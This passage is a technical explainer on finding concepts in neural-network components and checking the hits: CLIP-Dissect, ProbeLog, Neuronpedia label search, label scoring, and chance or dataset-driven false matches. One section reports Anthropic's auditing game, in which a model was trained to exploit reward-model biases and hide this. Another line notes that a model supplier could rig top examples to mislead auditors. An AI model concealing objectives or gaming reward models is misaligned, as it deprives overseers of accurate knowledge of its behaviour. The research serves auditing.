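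Cosine similarity over the whole dataset, the obvious way to compare the two patterns, works badly. In a test on neurons with known meanings, it gave the correct label for 15.9% of them, while SoftWPMI, the measure the researchers prefer, did so for 95.0%. The researchers suspect that cosine similarity gives too much weight to pictures that barely activate the neuron.

SoftWPMI (soft weighted pointwise mutual information) uses only the 100 pictures that activate a neuron most. For neuron $k$ and word $t$, the score is

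$$S(k,t)=\sum_x \log\bigl(1-w_k(x)\,(1-p(t\mid x))\bigr)-\lambda\log p(t)$$

Here $p(t\mid x)$ is the probability that CLIP assigns to the word for picture $x$, out of all the words on the list. The weight $w_k(x)$ falls from 0.998 for the neuron's top picture to 0.97 for its hundredth, and is zero for all others. A picture that fits the word perfectly adds nothing to the sum, while one that doesn't fit at all subtracts 6.2 if it is the top picture and 3.5 if it is the hundredth. Because a single picture can lower the score by only a limited amount, a neuron scores well if most of its top pictures fit the word.

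The last term lowers the score of words that fit the top pictures of many neurons in the layer, and $\lambda$ sets by how much. This helps with labelling because it stops a vague word from becoming the label of every neuron. In a search for one word, however, $p(t)$ is the same for every neuron in the layer, so it doesn't change their order. It can affect the order only when the user compares neurons from different layers.

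The word list affects a search because the words compete for each picture. If the list contains both "watermark" and "lettering", most of the probability for a picture of a shop sign will likely go to "lettering". Adding near misses to the list therefore makes a search more specific. Because of this competition, scores from different lists aren't comparable.

SoftWPMI penalizes polysemantic neurons. If half of a neuron's top 100 pictures fit "feather" perfectly and the other half don't fit at all, the sum is about −216. A neuron whose pictures all fit moderately well, with a probability of 0.3 each, gets about −117 and ranks higher. Someone looking for every neuron that responds to feathers could easily miss the first neuron. Looking at each neuron's top pictures in groups would also help here.

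Since CLIP scores every picture for every word, CLIP-Dissect can sometimes identify a concept that the dataset doesn't contain. Oikarinen and Weng tested this with CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures with no dogs or birds. The program still found the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It correctly labelled two heron neurons using pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, presumably because these share shapes or surroundings with herons. Most of the dog and bird labels were wrong, however, so a dataset that contains the concept is much better.

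Averaging each neuron's activation grid also discards where in the picture the neuron responded, and the researchers say this makes simple visual patterns harder to detect.

In *Visualizing Intermediate Neurons of Convolutional Neural Networks via CLIP-Dissect*, Battikha, Luo and Pandya (2024) describe a website they built from these scores during a summer project. Visitors can search a network such as ResNet-50 for a concept and explore its layers and neurons, which are illustrated with pictures from the Broden dataset. The site used the output of a labelling method as a search index a year before SemanticLens appeared.

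### ProbeLog: finding whole classifiers

The same idea can find an entire model that recognises a concept, which is useful because documentation is often missing. Kahana, Nathan and colleagues (2025), in *Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?*, examined 1.2 million models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found that more than half had no description or an empty one. A model that can classify dogs may therefore be available even if no text about it mentions them.

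The ProbeLog method runs 4,000 fixed photographs through every classifier and records a list of 4,000 values for each output, such as the one for "dog". For a text query, CLIP produces a similar list by comparing the text with each photograph. ProbeLog puts the lists on a common scale and finds the outputs whose values are closest to CLIP's on the photographs that best match the query.

The researchers tested this on 1,500 classifiers they had trained on parts of ImageNet, with more than 85,000 outputs in total. The top result was correct for 43.8% of text queries, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. On 71 classifiers from Hugging Face, it was correct for 34.0%. When they compared the lists over all 4,000 photographs instead of only the best matches, accuracy fell to 16.9% and 22.6%, respectively. This agrees with Oikarinen and Weng's finding that the pictures with the strongest responses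 provide most of the useful information.

Running every photograph through every model takes a lot of computation, so Kahana and colleagues also gave each model a random selection and estimated the missing values from the other models. This gave similar accuracy with less than a third of the photographs. The choice of photographs matters more than their exact number. Everyday scenes worked reasonably well for ImageNet categories, but abstract computer-generated patterns reduced accuracy to 1.0%, and the researchers expect medical concepts to need medical pictures.

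### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods for finding components with embedding search. The computing cost is for each new concept, after any index is ready.

| Method | What the user needs | Cost of a new concept | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | A phrase or a few pictures, and an index of component vectors | Embedding the query | Missing a component whose average example hides the concept |
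| Single input | One text or picture | One run of the model | Returning components that respond to almost everything, or to one word |
| Contrast sets | Many examples with and without the concept, ideally in matched pairs | One run per example | Returning components for something else that differs between the sets |
| ESSI | An image generator with a sparse autoencoder, and a model that outlines objects | About 28 trillion operations, without a strength search | Keeping too few features, especially for small objects |
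| CLIP-Dissect | A phrase, a list of competing words, and stored scores and activations for a large set of pictures | Scoring the stored pictures for the new phrase | Ranking polysemantic components too low, or repeating CLIP's mistakes |

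## Searching written descriptions of language-model features

Most searches of language models compare a query with written descriptions of the model's features. Another language model reads the texts that most strongly activate each sparse-autoencoder feature and writes a short description of what they have in common. The search then ranks features by how similar the embeddings of their descriptions are to the embedding of the query.

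This search compares text with text, so it avoids the gap between CLIP's picture and text embeddings. However, it can't use any information about a feature that the feature's label leaves out.

### One query on Neuronpedia

By mid-2026, Neuronpedia offered this kind of search over 50 million features and other vectors, from dozens of models. Suppose a user wants to know whether Google's Gemma 2 9B has a feature for web searches:

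1. **Search.** The user types "search queries", and the site ranks features by how closely their descriptions match.
2. **Pick a candidate.** One label that fits belongs to feature 5946 in layer 10. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini described it as "terms and phrases related to searching and search queries", according to Neuronpedia.
3. **Read the feature's page.** It shows the texts that activate the feature most, how often the feature is active, and which tokens it makes the model more or less likely to write next.
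4. **Test new text.** The label would fit a feature for web searches, for police searches or for the word "search" in computer code. The user can type a sentence about each, plus one about looking something up that avoids the word "search", and see which tokens activate the feature.

The last step, testing the feature on new text, matters because the label and the top examples can both mislead. Neuronpedia's developers called such testing crucial for this reason when they relaunched the site as a platform for sparse autoencoders in 2024. They demonstrated it with a GPT-2 feature that seemed to be about Star Wars, which did activate on a new sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine.

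Lin (2025), who created Neuronpedia, went further in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* with a feature that seemed to respond to words beginning with "z". Lin tested it on 427 such words from a Scrabble list, and all of them activated it. This rules out a feature that responds only to "zebra" and a few other common words, but the feature might still respond to unusual words in general. Testing that would take a second list of words beginning with other letters.

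According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* page, many features have automatic labels, but a search can't find a feature without one, because the query has nothing to match. Label quality also varies. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the early labels, which the developers admitted in 2024 were "not currently amazing". Users have since been able to generate new labels with much stronger models, so a feature's rank can depend on when someone labelled it.

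### How labels go wrong

In July 2024, the non-profit research group EleutherAI published a labelling method that later became a standard tool. The method collects texts that activate a feature and puts double angle brackets around the tokens where its activation is high. In one example, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so a good label would mention idioms.

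A feature's label can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If the label is "the word 'stop'", a search for bus stops may return the feature, and a search for negated commands may miss it. If the label is "'stop' after 'don't'", the right search will probably find the feature, but the user won't learn that "won't stop" activates it too.

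The choice of examples affects which error is more likely. EleutherAI found that labels written from only the strongest examples were too narrow, while labels written from examples across the whole range of activations also fitted the weaker examples. According to its documentation, Neuronpedia shows the labelling model a feature's top activations, so many of Neuronpedia's labels may be too narrow.

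A short label also suits a component with one meaning better than a polysemantic one. If half of a feature's examples are about tax and half about rowing, its label may cover only tax, or be as vague as "technical terms". This may be a smaller problem in recent models than researchers once thought. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026) discusses an estimate by the interpretability company Goodfire that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Mowshowitz considers the work important but cautions that the figure isn't directly comparable with much lower earlier ones. If the estimate is right, searching labels of ordinary neurons could become more useful. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* lists 8.6 million neurons that users can already look up.

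Even rare labelling errors can fill a results list with false matches, because most features are unrelated to any given query. Suppose that 20 of a million features respond to deception and that 16 of those are labelled correctly. If one in 10,000 of the other features is wrongly labelled as responding to deception, a search for deception will return about 100 false matches along with the 16 correct ones. Only about 14% of the 116 results would then be correct.

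### Measuring the quality of labels

To test a label, EleutherAI gives it to a language model and asks which of several new texts should activate the feature. For each feature, the test uses 50 texts that do activate it, five from each tenth of its activation distribution, and 20 random texts that don't. The score, called balanced accuracy, is the average of two proportions:

$$\text{score}=\tfrac12\,(\text{share of activating texts accepted}+\text{share of other texts rejected})$$

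Guessing would score 0.5. EleutherAI warns that random texts are a weak test of whether a label is too broad, as the "stop" feature illustrates. The table covers a hypothetical case in which half of the feature's activations follow "don't" and half follow "won't", the random texts don't contain "stop", and the testing model applies each label perfectly.

| Label | Score with random texts | Score with other uses of "stop" |
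|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| the word "stop" (too broad) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "stop" after "don't" (too narrow) | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With random texts, the broad label gets a perfect score even though it would often mislead someone searching. A high published score is therefore better evidence that a label covers the texts that activate the feature than that it excludes similar texts that don't.

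Another of EleutherAI's tests catches some of these errors. A language model reads the label and writes ten new texts that should activate the feature. For a significant fraction of the 300 GPT-2 feature labels tested, the texts failed to activate the feature. The researchers suggest that the labels left out necessary context or that the model wrote poor examples. This test is closer to what someone searching for a concept needs, because it shows whether the feature responds to new examples of what the label describes.

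Comparisons with people give a mixed picture. EleutherAI found that its automatic labels resembled human ones, but one researcher wrote all the human labels, for only 35 features. *Automating interpretability with agents* reports a more surprising result. Its experiment compared three sources of labels:

| Source of the labels | Score |
|---|---|
| EleutherAI's standard program | 84% |
| An AI agent that could investigate each feature | 82% |
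| Human interpretability researchers using Neuronpedia | 58% |

The write-up treats this as weak evidence that the features limit the scores, since an unclear feature has no good short description. The human score may also be low because of how the descriptions were tested. The experts could change a feature's strength and watch what the model wrote, so they may have described effects that don't count in a test based on activating texts. EleutherAI likewise notes that people don't always write labels that do well on its tests, and that labels people like may need to be scored differently.

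*FADE* (2025) similarly finds that methods built around a single score often produce incomplete or misleading descriptions. It scores descriptions on clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness. Its "clarity" is unrelated to the SemanticLens clarity score. It also finds that stronger labelling models and more examples in the prompt improve the descriptions.

Testing labels can cost much more than writing them. For *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), labelling 540 features cost about $5 and scoring the labels cost about $45. Labelling can be even cheaper per feature at scale. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The cost of scoring is probably one reason only some of Neuronpedia's labels have scores. A user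 who has narrowed a search to ten features can afford to test each much more thoroughly.

### Describing what a feature does to the output

Some features have no clear pattern in the texts that activate them. EleutherAI describes one in Pythia, a small language model, that activates on assorted function words and punctuation marks. The pattern is much clearer in the tokens it promotes, which are "she", "her", "herself" and their variants. A label based only on the activating texts would mention punctuation, so a search for "female pronouns" would miss a feature that helps the model write them.

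*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used a score based on what happens when a program changes a feature's activation. They found it could account for features that existing methods missed. EleutherAI had argued for tests of this kind in its earlier post, citing Huang's 2023 work.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) instead changes how the descriptions are made. It introduces two ways of describing a feature by its effect on the model's output, and tests descriptions against both the inputs that activate a feature and the outputs it influences. Combining these methods with the usual one, which uses the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, gave the best results on both tests. The output-based descriptions were often more abstract than the input-based ones,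 and sometimes the two together suggested a meaning that neither gave alone.

EleutherAI, by contrast, found no significant gain from giving the labelling model extra information such as promoted tokens. The findings barely conflict, because EleutherAI's main tests covered only which texts activate a feature. For search, it makes sense to store the description of what activates a feature separately from the description of what output it promotes. Someone looking for features that detect insults needs different results from someone looking for features that make a model write them, and a merged label could hide the difference.

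### Looking for a hidden objective

Anthropic has tested whether features help auditors in an auditing game, which it introduced in 2025. The auditor receives a model with a secret objective and must work out that objective. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic made the model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5.

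The model's developers added invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study to its training text. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide this. To win, an auditor has to discover not only the model's odd habits but also that it has learned they exploit errors in reward models.

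Some auditors did win with the help of interpretability tools, but according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), those tools worked by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that the automated auditors Anthropic built later could succeed with features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the autoencoder's training text left out the invented documents. The features may therefore have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search those documents.

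Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on general text only and gave its features to agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The features didn't reliably improve the agents' results, whether or not the agents could also search the training data. The agents found features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself. Better labels wouldn't have solved this, because a search can't return a feature the autoencoder never learned.

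When agents could search the text that contained the invented documents, many typed "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately. Agents did worse when they could also search the data from later training, because they mostly looked there instead. In this game, an ordinary document search was enough when the right data was available. Features trained on general text added little without that data.

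Conversation alone can also uncover a lot of odd behaviour. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. Finding the reason behind a behaviour seems to be harder, and a tool that reads activations is more useful for that.

All of these results on features come from one artificial model. *AuditBench* (2026) provides a broader test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An investigating agent can use different sets of tools on the same models, which makes it easier to see whether adding feature search to conversation helps.

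### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried a method that needs neither features nor labels. A natural language autoencoder translates a model's activations at one token directly into a few short paragraphs. It consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. One, the verbalizer $V$, turns the activations $h$ into text. The other, the reconstructor $R$, tries to recover the activations from that text alone. Training reduces the average error:

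$$\text{error}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(V(h))\rVert^2$$

If the text leaves out something important, the reconstruction is less accurate. But this objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. After that, the reconstruction explained about 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raised this to 60% to 80%.

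The translations can be searched like any other text. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or other languages. Researchers investigating this searched the translations from five such conversations for the names of languages. The name of the language the model eventually answered in appeared well before the switch, while other foreign languages were hardly mentioned. This led the researchers to suspect training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they later found such examples.

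This search can show that the model represented "Russian" at a particular token in a conversation, but not which feature or neuron was responsible. The verbalizer writes a new description for each set of activations, so it isn't limited to concepts that a sparse autoencoder has learned.

That flexibility helped in the auditing game. Anthropic reports that agents with the translation tool found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. A successful agent typically got the model to show one of its habits, translated the activations from that answer, and found a description that mentioned known reward-model biases.

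Still, at least 85% of those audits failed, even though the researchers chose a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias, an advantage a real auditor wouldn't have. Descriptions from a translator for a later layer included specific habits but not the motivation behind them. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the audited model, so it already contained some knowledge of the fictional study. A company auditing its own model could start with a copy too, but outsiders often can't.

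The translations also contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one translation named a source that did not appear in the text. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Searching the translations for repeated themes is therefore safer than relying on a single striking sentence. False claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch than false claims about the text, which are easy to check.

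The amount of computation required also limits the method. Each translation takes about 500 tokens, so translating every token of a 10,000-token conversation means generating about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer conversations. A sparse autoencoder needs only a simple calculation for each token, so it is better suited to scanning large amounts of text.

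Anthropic has nevertheless used the translations in its pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, though its researchers try to confirm findings with independent methods before fully trusting them. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods for monitoring activations directly.

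## Why unrelated components can rank high

Ambiguous wording and the averaging of polysemantic components, both discussed earlier, cause some of the false matches near the top of a ranking. Several other causes are possible, and each needs a different check.

### Chance

When a user searches the 3,840 channels at the ends of ResNet50v2's blocks for something the network has never learned, the scores still vary a little. If the scores were independent and roughly normal, the top scorer among 3,840 unrelated components would be about 3.6 standard deviations above the average. The table gives the same calculation for larger indexes.

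| Number of unrelated components | Best score (standard deviations above average) | Tenth-best score |
|---|---|---|
| 3,840 (ResNet50v2's block outputs) | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 73,728 (a sparse autoencoder on a small language model) | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| 34 million (the largest autoencoder on Claude 3 Sonnet) | 5.5 | 5.0 |

A score that would be unusual for a component chosen in advance is therefore ordinary at the top of a ranked list. A fixed threshold doesn't solve this. If unrelated alignment scores were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, about 24 of the 3,840 components would still pass the threshold of 0.025 that Dreyer and colleagues used for labelling.

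Real scores aren't independent. For example, the many "dog" neurons in ResNet50v2's last layer have similar vectors, so their scores rise and fall together. Several near-identical hits therefore don't independently confirm one another.

Neuroscience has a famous example of chance matches. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Their analysis tested a great many small regions separately, and some seemed to respond. According to *Go Figure* (2025), the study was meant to show only that such analyses must correct for the number of tests, though people often cite it as proof that brain scans are unreliable.

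*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the mistake on purpose, using the language model BERT with random weights. The experiment ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and compared patterns in each layer's activations with whether the sentence was positive. Some correlations passed the usual 5% significance test, although the network had learned nothing. They would probably not survive a correction, according to the paper.

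The same arithmetic applies to any search that runs a significance test on each component. Testing 3,840 unrelated components at the 5% level gives about 192 false matches. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each component has to pass at the 0.0013% level. This makes even one false match unlikely, but it also rejects weak true matches. Controlling the false discovery rate is more lenient. It limits only the expected share of false matches among the accepted components, which suits a search whose hits someone will check.

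An embedding search has no ready-made significance test, but control queries can take its place. There are three useful kinds:

- **Nonsense words** reveal components that match almost any text.
- **Concepts absent from the data** show how high the best score gets when there is nothing to find. "Mammogram" is probably such a concept for a classifier trained on ImageNet.
- **Random ordinary words** give a whole distribution of best scores. Some of these words will have real matches in the network, so this is a harder test than it needs to be.

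To compare queries fairly, the user can express each one's best score in standard deviations above that query's own average:

$$z_{\max}=\frac{\max_k a_k-\bar a}{s_a}$$

Here $\bar a$ and $s_a$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores $a_k$ over all components. This also works with the SemanticLens library's scores, because the factor that changes from phrase to phrase cancels out. If $r$ of $B$ control queries do at least as well as the real one, the estimated probability of such a result by chance is

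$$p=\frac{r+1}{B+1}$$

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a test of this kind to compare a network with randomised copies, and notes that 20 draws are enough to get a p-value below 0.05. The control words should be about as concrete and common as the real query, since both properties affect CLIP's scores.

Looking at the concept examples catches most chance matches if the concept is rare. Suppose that 1% of the pictures in the dataset have a watermark and that an unrelated component's 30 examples are a random draw. The chance that at least one of 3,840 such components has five or more watermarked examples is about 4%. For a concept that appears in 60% of the pictures, such as "outdoors", about one of the 3,840 would have at least 27 matching examples. A broad query therefore needs a stricter check than a narrow one. These figures understate the risk of chance matches, because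 real examples resemble one another more than random draws do.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how well a concept can be predicted just by having many features to choose from. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. In one version, they kept the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature at random values, and trained only the activation thresholds and output directions. For each concept, such as sentiment or profession, they picked the feature whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, and predicted the concept from that feature alone. The predictions were right 65% of the time, compared with 70% for an ordinary autoencoder and 50% for guessing.

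The researchers conclude that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. "Chance" is a little too strong, because the language model was trained normally, and even a random direction through its activations reflects some of what it has learned. Still, a feature that does much better than guessing may have no particular connection to the concept.

### Concepts that appear together

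Neurons for noses and eyes activate on much the same pictures. Suppose a user looks for an eye neuron with 100 pictures that show eyes and 100 that don't. If 95 of the eye pictures also show a nose and none of the others do, a perfect nose neuron has a difference in frequency of 0.95. A perfect eye neuron has 1.00, so the two are hard to tell apart, and collecting more pictures of the same kind won't help. If the user instead chooses negative examples that show noses but no eyes, the nose neuron's difference drops to −0.05, while the eye neuron's stays at 1.00.

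An embedding search over cropped examples has less of this problem, since the crops for a nose neuron should centre on noses. But cropping keeps any background that the component responds to. Dreyer and colleagues labelled neuron 179 in ResNet50v2's layer 3 "long fur". When they traced its inputs, they found it relied on a grass component in the layer below, and concluded that it responds to long-furred animals on green grass. A search for "long fur" or "grass" could return this neuron, though each term describes only part of what it responds to.

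The same paper also attributes an unlabelled "Indian person" concept to neuron 179 in layer 3. One of the two numbers is probably a misprint, but the neuron may instead respond to several parts of one kind of scene, since the "ox" photographs often show a farmer ploughing a field. Looking at more photographs of ploughing wouldn't show which explanation is right.

The usual sign of this problem is that the same accompanying concept, such as grass, appears in nearly all of a component's examples. The heatmap used to make the crop helps show whether the neuron responds to the grass. Grass with high relevance is part of what activates the neuron, while grass that falls inside the crop but has almost no relevance misleads only the embedding model. For a firmer answer, the user needs pictures that show each concept without the other, such as long-furred animals on snow and empty lawns.

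### Dependence on the dataset

A component can also seem to represent different concepts in different datasets. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT. They then read the ten sentences that most activated each of several neurons in its last layer. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to those about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, its top sentences described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who looked at only one of these collections would have reached a clear but misleading conclusion about what the neuron represents.

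To find out how common this was, two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top examples or a random selection. The table shows how often both found a pattern.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets judged | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top examples of a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

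On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The result for random directions is more worrying because it means a clear theme among the top examples isn't evidence that a neuron is special. It contrasts with the rotation experiment on AlexNet, where random mixtures of channels matched far fewer concepts than the channels themselves. The two experiments measured different things, but a user shouldn't assume that single neurons are equally meaningful in every network.

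Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest in any direction tend to be close together and share a theme. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so a different group ranks highest in each. The researchers consider annotator error another possible cause, since people also saw patterns in random sentences.

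Some directions did have a more general meaning. A word's frequency rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased for 27.0% of word–neuron pairs in the novels and 22.7% in the Wikipedia passages. Only 5.9% of pairs showed the same trend in both, compared with about 3% expected if the two collections were unrelated. Most of the trends in one collection didn't carry over to the other.

Later researchers have tried to avoid the problem by using mixed data. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, a large dataset built from many smaller ones, and checked that each set of top prompts came from at least two of them. The researchers also expected the neurons they studied to be more consistent because each was associated with predicting one particular token. They acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in certain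 contexts.

A stricter check is to collect the top examples from each dataset separately, because when datasets are mixed, one can supply nearly all of them. For an image classifier, someone could build one index from ImageNet and another from street scenes, then run the same query on both. A neuron for round metal objects might look like a saucepan neuron in the ImageNet index and a wheel neuron in the street-scene index. If a component ranks high in only one index, the user should first check whether the other dataset contains the concept.

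### Relying on the strongest examples

Even within one dataset, the pictures that activate a neuron most may not resemble the others it responds to. If a neuron is active on 5,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, its 30 concept examples are only 0.6% of the pictures it responds to. For example, a neuron for fine diagonal lines might respond most strongly to a watermark repeated across a whole photograph, though it usually responds to fences and tennis rackets. This neuron could rank first for "watermark", and all 30 of its examples would seem to confirm the match.

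*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on language-model features, reported a similar gap. Feature descriptions scored significantly lower on random text fragments alone than on a mixture of top and random fragments. The descriptions still had some value, since the autoencoder's features did better than the alternatives in the study, but they fitted the strongest activations better than the full range.

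Like random texts, top examples are a weak test of whether a description is too broad. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) give the example of a neuron that activates only on pets. Its top pictures fit "animal" as well as they fit "pet". They also advise testing a description on different data from that used to produce it. In a search, a component's concept examples can therefore suggest what it responds to, but testing that suggestion requires other examples.

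The simplest control is to sort all the pictures that activate a component into bands by activation strength and look at a few from each. In the watermark example, the middle bands would show fences and rackets. A small sample is often enough. If none of 20 pictures chosen at random from the middle bands shows the concept, the user can be about 95% confident that fewer than 14% of the pictures in those bands show it.

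Someone who controls a model can also deliberately change which examples activate a component most, so an auditor who doesn't trust the model's supplier needs evidence beyond those examples.

### Errors of the embedding model

The embedding model may also score the crops wrongly. CLIP sometimes matches a picture because of the words written in it rather than its other content, as when it returned a picture of the word "blue" for "blue mood". A search for "pharmacy" could therefore return a neuron that responds to any lettering, if a few of its crops show pharmacy signs. Networks trained on ImageNet do have neurons for writing. In their map of a ResNet50's components, Dreyer and colleagues found a distinct cluster for Chinese text, which they note is a known spurious clue in ImageNet.

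To test for this, the user can blur the writing in the crops, embed them again and see whether the component falls in the ranking. This test doesn't work when the concept is itself a kind of writing. In that case, it is more useful to compare the query with others, such as "lettering" and "street sign".

Social bias can enter the ranking in the same way. Suppose the embedding model places faces from one ethnic group closer to the word "criminal" than other faces. A neuron that responds to those faces would then rank high in a search for "criminal", even if the classifier has no such association. An auditor might report the embedding model's bias as a fault in the classifier. The warning sign is that none of the examples show the concept, and none could here because a face doesn't show whether someone has committed a crime. This is another reason to search for visible things.

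Dreyer and colleagues found that newer and more capable CLIP models matched people's judgments more closely about which groups of pictures were similar. This is a reason to prefer a newer model, but it offers little protection against social bias, because those people may have the same bias.

Repeating the search with another embedding model is a reasonable check, although models trained on similar pictures and captions from the web can make the same mistakes. For an image query, DINOv2 is a good second model because it was trained on pictures without captions. If a component ranks high with both CLIP and DINOv2, its rank is less likely to result from an association between words and faces in CLIP's training captions.

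The most direct control tests the embedding model without the network under study. The user collects, say, 50 pictures that show the concept and 50 similar ones that don't, and computes each picture's similarity to the query. If the two groups get about the same scores, the embedding model can't recognise the concept, and its ranking of components for that query means very little. This control is especially useful in specialised fields such as dermatology.

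### Features in untrained networks

Even a network with random weights can contain components that look meaningful. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with randomised weights. Another language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each label to judge whether marked tokens in a text activated the feature.

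On the largest model, the labels scored about as well for the randomised copies as for the trained network, though the trained network had a clearer lead in the smaller models. When the researchers replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared, the scores fell almost to the level of guessing. The high scores therefore didn't come from a labelling model's ability to make up a convincing description of anything.

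A likely explanation is that much of the structure is already in the text. Suppose an input $x$ is a mixture of a few out of many possible parts, written $x=Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the parts and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$, even a random one, gives

$$Wx=(WD)z$$

The output is still a mixture with the same few non-zero entries, but the parts are different. So an autoencoder can find a feature for the word "Monday" in a random network, and the label "the word Monday" will score well. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, but they don't determine which effect matters more.

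The features did differ in how many words they responded to. The researchers measured this with the entropy

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples. A feature that activates only on "Monday" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to all seven days of the week has 2.8. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In the randomised copies, most features kept responding to one or a few tokens. Low entropy is therefore a useful warning sign in a search for an abstract concept. If a hit for "deception" activates only on the word "lie", it may be no more than an untrained network could provide.

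Heap and colleagues note that these results don't mean autoencoders learn nothing from trained networks. They tested only one family of models, and they cite earlier work in which trained networks, including one-layer language models and models trained on chess games, did clearly better.

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's output direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The feature labels scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. The constraint left a lot of room for learning, so this result is less damning than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to it. When the researchers fixed at random which inputs activate each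 feature, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. That is a much weaker result, though still surprisingly high for random activation patterns.

Their experiment on artificial data points to another source of false matches. They generated activations from 3,200 known features, ranging from common to very rare. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, almost all among the most common, yet reconstructed the activations fairly well. The fourth recovered 43%. If real autoencoders behave similarly, a search for a rare concept will often return a feature for something more common, because the autoencoder hasn't learned the right one.

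Running the same query on a randomised copy of the network gives a baseline for component search. In an image classifier with random weights, some channel will probably respond to green, and if its top pictures are mostly lawns, it will rank high for "grass". If the trained network's best score is no higher than the random copy's, that score isn't evidence that training produced a grass component. The random weights should have the same mean and variance as the trained ones in each layer. Heap and colleagues found that copies made this way resembled the trained network more closely than its actual starting weights did, so they are a stricter baseline.

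A randomised copy needs its own index, which takes as much computation as the original one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists alternatives that take less computation, such as randomising a single block or randomly rotating a layer's activations. Rotation keeps everything the network has learned, so it tests something different from random weights. If random mixtures of channels match "grass" as well as the best single channel does, the layer may well contain information about grass, but the match is not a good reason to single out that channel.

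## Checking that a component responds to the concept

Testing whether a component responds to a concept requires pictures that the search didn't use, because the pictures that put the component near the top of a ranking can't also confirm that it belongs there. The test also needs labels for which pictures show the concept, and a score that falls when the description is wrong. Such a test shows only what activates the component. Finding out whether the network uses the component requires interventions, which come later.

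### A procedure for testing a hit

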